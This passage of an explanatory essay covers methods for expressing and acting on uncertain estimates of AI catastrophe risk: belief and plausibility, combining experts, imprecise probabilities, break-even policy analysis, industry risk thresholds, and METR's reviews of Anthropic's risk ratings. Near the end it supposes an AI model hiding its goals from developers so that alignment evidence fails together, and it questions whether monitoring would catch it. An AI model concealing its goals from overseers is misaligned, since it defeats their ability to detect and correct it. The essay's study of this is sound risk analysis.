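| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant, like someone who gives a 25% chance of drawing a diamond from a full deck. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence, and the little there is favours safety by three to one. A government might pay for more research after hearing from the second expert, but the first expert's answer implies that research would be pointless.

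To find out which an expert means, Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers might show that people disagree about something other than what they thought. The sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration gave probabilities that differed 250-fold. Lohn shows that both could still have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much is unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments suggest that their beliefs in catastrophe differed too.

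Lohn's formula for probability is less convincing than the triplets themselves. If an expert had slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], the formula would give a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 50.5%. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the formula gives 25% and an even split gives 49.9%. A triplet therefore doesn't determine a probability until someone decides how to treat the ignorance.

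### Combining two experts

Lohn works through an example with two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. He multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

1. Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
2. Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
3. They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

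Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief, plausibility and probability are all 4.2%. Ron Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance instead. It gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as independent sources who each found evidence against a catastrophe, which together make a stronger case against it. If both experts instead started from the same 10% base rate and each found some evidence of danger, Bayes' rule would count the base rate only once and give 28%. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and talk to one another, so they are rarely independent.

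The result also depends on how the analyst interprets the experts' remaining 85% and 80%:

| Interpretation of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
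| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

When experts interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. With 30% reliability, this method gives a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%.

The methods can give varied and sometimes strange results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. He also warns that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that they could be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them. His main aim is to help people think and communicate clearly about risk, with accuracy second. But a high plausibility could easily mislead people if, for example, a newspaper reported that an expert finds AI catastrophe "99.7% plausible" when the expert only meant that almost nothing is known.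 Such a statement is also very hard to test because it is consistent with either outcome.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1984. Sentz and Ferson (2002) retell his example in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, which gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 goes to pairs of diagnoses that conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

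Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion completely by giving it 0%, and the second did the same with meningitis. If both doctors are completely reliable, only a tumour is left. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities with Bayes' rule would give the same answer, so Zadeh's example is no reason to prefer ordinary probability.

Allowing for a small chance of error removes the problem. If each doctor is 90% reliable and the remaining 10% counts as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for a tumour. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for such calculations, assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and calculates a plausibility of 99% for meningitis, 99% for concussion and 2% for a tumour. Yager's rule uses the doctors' original numbers and treats nearly everything as ignorance, so the patient would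 have reason to see a third doctor.

Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argue that the rule should combine two sources only if a single population of cases could fit both without conflict. The two doctors fail this test. So do Lohn's two experts, because no population can have a catastrophe in both exactly 15% and exactly 20% of cases. John Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different model of the evidence, in which the restriction doesn't apply.

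The replies resolve the mathematical problem, but an analyst of AI risk still has to decide how reliable each expert is before combining their views, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to judge that by.

### A set of probabilities instead of one

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a range or set of probabilities. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) explains its appeal with an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence is so unspecific that any exact probability of the next object being toothpaste seems arbitrary, even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable.

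A set of probabilities can also contain information that its lowest and highest values don't. Suppose someone's estimates of AI risk run from 2% to 20% without a new safety law and from 1% to 10% with it. The ranges overlap, so they alone don't show that the law would help. But if every probability in the set halves when the law passes, the person is sure that the law helps and unsure only about the size of the risk. Keynes thought people could often compare probabilities they couldn't measure, and a set can represent such comparisons.

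Elga, a philosopher at Princeton University, nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. He imagines someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 10% to 80% and knows that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

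Taking both bets guarantees a $5 profit. These are the average gains she would expect at different probabilities of rain:

| Probability of rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Someone with an exact probability will always want at least one of the bets, since A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. For someone with a range of 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to refuse either. But if she refuses both, she gives up the $5 she was certain to gain by taking both.

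Elga considers several ways the bettor could avoid this. She could act on the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she would bet like someone with an exact probability, and her range would serve no purpose. She could narrow her range to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet isn't evidence of rain. She could also plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that the refusal is in the past, and Bet B offers the same money whether or not the bettor was offered Bet A.

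Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability for both choices. Others think the person choosing can avoid the loss. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected gain is highest.

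That rule does lead her to refuse both bets if she considers each alone, because their lowest expected gains are −$5 and −$7.50. The rule works better if she looks ahead. Once she has accepted Bet A, adding Bet B raises her lowest expected gain from −$5 to +$5, so she knows she will take it. Accepting Bet A therefore gets her a certain $5, while refusing it gets her nothing. Elga's case is a good warning against making related decisions separately, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses a range of probabilities must choose badly.

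His argument is also about rational belief, and he allows that two rational people with the same evidence could have different exact probabilities. Even if he is right, an expert who would bet at 5% can still report that the evidence is compatible with any probability from 1% to 20%.

### Choosing the ends of a range

A range needs two numbers, and each can seem as arbitrary as the single number it replaces. It can be hard to justify 1% to 20% over 0.5% to 30%, for example. A range of 0% to 100% avoids the choice, but no evidence could ever narrow it, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

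Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, proposes treating imprecise belief as a kind of vagueness, which he thinks also avoids Elga's argument. People use "tall" successfully without an exact height at which it starts to apply, and a range of probabilities could similarly have blurred ends. That may describe a person's state of mind well, but someone writing a report still has to give two specific numbers as the ends of the range.

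A more practical answer is to explain where the ends of a range came from. For example, half the answers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey were between 1% and 25%, which anyone with the data can check. That range describes how much the respondents disagreed, and the real risk might be higher or lower. A forecaster who gives a range should make clear whether it describes disagreement among respondents or limits on the real risk.

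### Three kinds of confidence

Intelligence agencies often attach "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence to a judgment. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) argue that these labels combine three separate things:

- Reliability of the evidence: how much the judgment rests on facts about the case rather than prior assumptions.
- Range of reasonable opinion: how far informed people could disagree.
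- Responsiveness to new information: how much the judgment might change with further study in the time available.

In 2007, American analysts were almost certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the programme's other parts, so the CIA's director told President Bush that the judgment was low-confidence. Bush decided not to attack, partly because the reactor was years from producing weapons material, which left time to learn more.

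President Obama had weaker evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why the estimates differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, but his own work on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Averaging the two numbers would have hidden this difference in judgment. By spring 2011 the agency had run out of practical ways to learn more, and waiting gave bin Laden a chance to leave, so Obama ordered the raid.

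Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people understand these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three invented cases, including a possible hostage rescue, and varied the probability and each of the three kinds of confidence. All four factors affected the professionals' judgments. Whether new information might change the assessment had its largest effect on their willingness to wait. In another experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each kind of confidence on a five-point scale. Respondents gave all three kinds the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. The experiments show that people can use these distinctions, but not that doing so improves their decisions.

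How much new information changes forecasts about AI may depend on the question. The AI Futures Project drastically revised its dates for advanced AI within three months, so new evidence clearly affects those forecasts. Participants in the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, expected that even the most useful findings before 2030 would do little to settle their disagreement about extinction.

### The climate panel's two scales

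The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. The current rules come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Likelihood words stand for probabilities, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Confidence has no number and depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree.

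The panel's best estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 3.0°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4.0°C. *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (Denœux, 2026) uses this statement to distinguish what the evidence supports from what is merely compatible with it. Belief and plausibility express the same distinction.

The system has had problems. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out that one summary for policymakers used the likelihood words without their numbers, although research shows that readers interpret such words very differently. It also says that "high confidence" after a general statement can seem to mean little more than "we think that". According to *Confident, likely, or both?*, critics found that the panel's authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were still unclear.

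Separate wording for confidence and likelihood seems to affect how people think. In experiments reported in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, statements about confidence led participants to think about what they knew, while statements about likelihood led them to think about chance. Printing the number beside the word would solve one of the panel's problems. The inconsistency is harder to fix, because authors have to judge what counts as good evidence or wide agreement.

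### One estimate in five formats

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is a good example because he published so much about his uncertainty. His report doesn't include a plausibility, so the triplet below uses 60%, an assumption about what he would say. That makes N 0.4. For the probability to be 5%, C must be 0.4 × 5/95, or about 0.021, which leaves 0.579 for ignorance.

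| Format | Carlsmith's estimate | What the format adds |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 5% | A number to compare with other risks |
| Triplet | [0.021, 0.4, 0.579], with a belief of 2.1% and a plausibility of 60% | How much of the uncertainty is ignorance |
| Range | About 1% to 40%, from his own low and high values for each step | How much the answer depends on his inputs |
| Three kinds of confidence | Evidence: mostly argument and judgment. Opinion: reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. New information: he at least doubled his estimate by May 2022. | Why the estimate is uncertain and whether it might soon change |
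| Climate panel | Very unlikely (0–10%), low confidence | A short warning not to rely on the number |

Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% would change the climate panel's wording to "unlikely", but it is still well inside his original range.

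## Deciding whether to act on the number

Carlsmith's move from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" matters to a government only if it changes what the government should do. That depends on the cost of a precaution, the share of the risk it removes and the size of the loss. On average, a precaution pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above a break-even value:

break-even probability = cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

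Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, which is somewhat less than the world produces in a year. The policy breaks even if the probability of the loss without it is $10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion), or 0.1%.

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Whether this eightfold difference matters depends on the loss:

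| Loss | Break-even | Average saving at 0.38% | Average saving at 3% | Is the policy worth 1 unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | 0.1% | 3.8 units | 30 units | Yes on both estimates |
| 1,000 units | 1% | 0.38 units | 3 units | Only on the experts' estimate |
| 100 units | 10% | 0.04 units | 0.3 units | No on both estimates |

People who disagree about the risk can therefore agree about a policy, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of the break-even value. Medians don't show the full range of disagreement. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, so at least three quarters of them should support a policy that breaks even at 0.1%. More than half of the superforecasters should support it too, but the lowest quarter gave estimates close to zero.

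Better estimates are valuable only when the plausible range includes the break-even value. Suppose a government considers 0.38% and 3% equally likely to be correct. With a 1,000-unit loss, adopting the policy now gains 0.69 units on average. If the government could first find out which estimate was right, it would adopt the policy only in the 3% case and gain 1 unit on average, so finding out is worth up to 0.31 units. With a 10,000-unit loss, it would adopt the policy either way, so finding out would be worth nothing.

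The share of the risk that a policy removes is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Estimating it requires conditional forecasts, with and without the policy, and few exist. A policy might even increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do. If they are right, a higher probability of catastrophe is a stronger reason to oppose restrictions.

A probability also doesn't show what kind of danger to prepare for. Harford retells the strategist Kees van der Heijden's story about a large mainframe maker. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would use it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Two governments that agree on a 3% risk from AI may likewise need different policies if one fears engineered diseases and the other fears losing control of AI systems.

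### Very large stakes

Gowers made the same kind of argument but left out the cost when he calculated that a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He took 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its value would save only about 820,000 lives.

The calculation doesn't show that anyone can achieve such a cut. If a research institute had a one in 1,000 chance of achieving it, the expected benefit would be about 8,200 lives, compared with about eight if the chance were one in a million. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those chances, and the institute might also do harm, for instance by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself expects better mathematical foundations to do far less for safety, especially in the short term, than an international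 treaty to slow AI development.

Critics distrust this kind of argument because a large enough loss justifies action at almost any probability. If the loss in the first example rises from 10,000 units to a billion, the break-even probability falls to one in 100 million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Some people count everyone who might ever be born among the losses from extinction, which would make preventing it always everyone's top priority. Even if future generations aren't counted, billions of lives are at stake, so a 1% risk could justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think it very unwise to base such a decision on a number produced without a method.

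The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000 with practice, but not about 1 in a billion. The tournament's medians, about 1 in 260 and 1 in 33, are high enough to take seriously without astronomical stakes. This is a good answer for people who accept estimates of that size, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, whose figure is 0.00002% (1 in 5 million), or Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that the estimates have any basis.

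*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* identifies another flaw in the original wager. Many religions promise eternal rewards, and there could be a god who punishes believers, so the argument doesn't show what to believe. AI policy has a similar difficulty, because a ban on advanced AI might prevent one extinction and cause another, for example by depriving people of a technology they need to stop a pandemic. If extinction is the loss in both cases, making it a thousand times worse multiplies both sides equally. Whether the ban is a good idea then depends on how much it changes the probability of each extinction, which is what people know least about.

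### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection applies even when the stakes aren't extreme. In their view, a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability has to explain it to them, and it needs the forecaster's reasons to do so. Someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because others can ignore them.

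Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A restriction would mostly hurt the people and companies that benefit from these models, and they could fairly ask why they should make that sacrifice for a speculative danger. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions, but they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. If people ever used low estimates to justify restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want those estimates examined as strictly as high ones.

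A probability estimate may also convey less than it seems to. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of hers. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

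The demand for reasons is fair, but a government can meet it and still use probabilities. It could publish the level of risk at which a policy breaks even, along with its reasons for thinking the actual risk is higher. "The risk is above 0.1%" is easier to defend than "the risk is 3%". Opponents can then challenge either the reasons or the break-even calculation.

It's also less clear who bears the burden of proof than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could ask for a justification too. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect companies to show that their products are safe enough. But those industries have long records of failures to learn from, so their companies can supply the kind of evidence that AI developers lack.

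Uncertainty is a problem for both supporters and opponents of restrictions on AI. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could call the estimates unreliable and still be confident that restrictions would probably increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology. They promised to argue for it in a later essay, so the objection doesn't refute their claim, but the claim needs as much support as the claim that restrictions would reduce the risk.

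If a policy is worth its cost only when the risk is above 0.1%, a legislature that rejects it purely because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it declines to give an estimate. If the legislature instead rejects the policy because the policy violates someone's rights, the decision doesn't depend on whether the estimates are reliable.

Defenders of numerical estimates argue that politicians and experts make forecasts anyway, and that words such as "negligible" obscure how likely they think an event is. On January 28, 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December. Their estimate was 45% on the day Biden spoke and 70% two weeks later, and Russia invaded on February 24. Anyone following those numbers could see the danger growing more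 clearly than they could have from a series of adjectives. But an invasion within months, with troops gathering at the border, is much easier to forecast than extinction from AI.

Comparing estimates can also show which questions underlie a disagreement, as it did in the adversarial collaboration. A major AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid might raise a sceptic's estimate tenfold but hardly change a worried person's, because she already expected such attacks. A government could then see that the two disagree about cyberattacks, which it can observe and prepare for.

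### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries set the acceptable probability of harm in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe several such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

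Spreading the tournament's medians evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 allows a rough comparison with the nuclear limits:

| Yearly risk of death to one person | |
|---|---|
| AI experts' median for extinction from AI | 1 in 2,600 |
| Unacceptable above this level (British nuclear plants) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI | 1 in 20,500 |
| Broadly acceptable below this level (British nuclear plants) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

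By this standard, the risk is unacceptable at the experts' estimate, and at the superforecasters' estimate companies would still have to reduce it as far as they reasonably could.

Limits for accidents that kill many people at once are stricter. For an event that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Both groups' estimates for an event that kills everyone are far above the loosest of these limits. The true risk would meet that limit only if the superforecasters' median were about 50 times too high. But limits that differ by a factor of 100,000 are political choices as well as technical ones, and a society that expected enormous benefits from AI might accept a higher risk.

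Koessler and colleagues don't recommend a strict numerical limit for AI, because the estimates are too unreliable. They propose that companies:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance that criminals acquire a biological weapon.
2. Model how the harm could happen, and use the model to find which AI capabilities would push the risk above that limit without further safeguards.
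3. Base decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

A risk estimate should "inform, but not determine" where capability limits are set and whether a company may proceed. If the estimate exceeds a risk limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers, without automatically having to stop the release. Setting the risk limit in advance still makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

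Acting on a company's own risk estimates gives the company a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring and releasing a biological weapon, so that no single expert controls the total. But this could introduce the multiple-stage fallacy. Regulators would also need to check the companies' calculations or make their own.

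Companies could also exploit the choice of baseline. If several are about to release similar models, each could argue that its model adds almost nothing to the danger because criminals could use a competitor's instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

The European Union's AI Act refers to probability but sets no numerical limit. Article 56, which governs the codes of practice for general-purpose AI, requires measures against systemic risks to be proportionate and to take account of "their severity and probability". Koessler and colleagues think numerical limits could be one way to meet this requirement. They consider governments the most legitimate bodies to set these limits but encourage companies to start experimenting with them.

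### A risk rated "low"

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words. On August 14, 2026, it raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold, or compare it with a break-even value. A reader might call a 1% chance of catastrophe low, although it would be far above the limits in aviation or nuclear power.

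Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into smaller claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears everywhere and has gone unnoticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim. Anthropic's alignment tests and its past experience with its models suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two lines of evidence concern training and suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely".

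Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at 50% and has four pieces of evidence. Two point to "unlikely" and would each lower her estimate to 25% on their own, and two point to "somewhat unlikely" and would each lower it to 40%. The likelihood ratios are then 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which multiply to about 0.05 and leave a probability of 4.7%. But if a model could hide its goals from its developers throughout, all four pieces might fail together. In the worst case they would count as only one, and her estimate would stay near 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the words alone aren't enough to check the conclusion.

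In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

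METR accepted the rating while rejecting much of the support for it. This matters for future models because limited capabilities will stop being reassuring as models improve. The review itself was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

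In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low" for the risk from AI automating research and development. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and had updated those for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report.

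Capability thresholds are easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, but someone still has to decide what result counts as crossing one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's assessments are ultimately a matter of "vibes". In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the new model hadn't crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what number would have crossed it. He thinks most such decisions turn out well, though he disputed one about the automation of AI research. If a company publishes the number that would cross a threshold before running the test, outsiders can check whether it followed its own rule.

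### Policies for the whole range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit many estimates of AI risk and would be useful "even if the risk is negligible." The commenter who questioned their confidence agreed, but asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. These two requirements can lead to different choices.

Suppose the loss is again 10,000 units and a government has three options:

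- Preparedness costs 1 unit, brings 2 units of other benefits, such as protection against natural epidemics, and removes 5% of the AI risk.
- Immediate restriction costs 50 units and removes half of the risk.
- Waiting for a warning costs 1 unit for monitoring. The government imposes the same restriction only if a warning appears, which happens in time in 60% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe. There is also a 5% chance of a false alarm in the other cases.

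The average gain or loss from each, in units, depends on the risk:

| Policy | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | +1 | +3 | +16 | +51 |
| Immediate restriction | −50 | −31 | +100 | +450 |
| Waiting for a warning | −3 | +8 | +86 | +294 |

Only preparedness passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it is worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, so a government could adopt it without settling the argument about p(doom). But preparedness gains 84 units less than immediate restriction at a risk of 3%, and 399 units less at 10%. The test protects people from needless burdens, but it doesn't ensure that a policy is enough if the worried experts are right.

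Waiting for a warning loses little if the risk is tiny, and if the risk is 3%, it gains most of what immediate restriction would. This approach also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to make policymaking more responsive to new evidence. The estimates still matter, because immediate restriction becomes the better choice above a risk of about 2.3%, which is between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

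The case for waiting also depends on warnings appearing in time. If they did so in only 10% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, the gain at a 3% risk would fall from 86 units to 11, and immediate restriction would be better than waiting if the risk were above about 1%. METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is therefore a reason to improve monitoring before relying on it.
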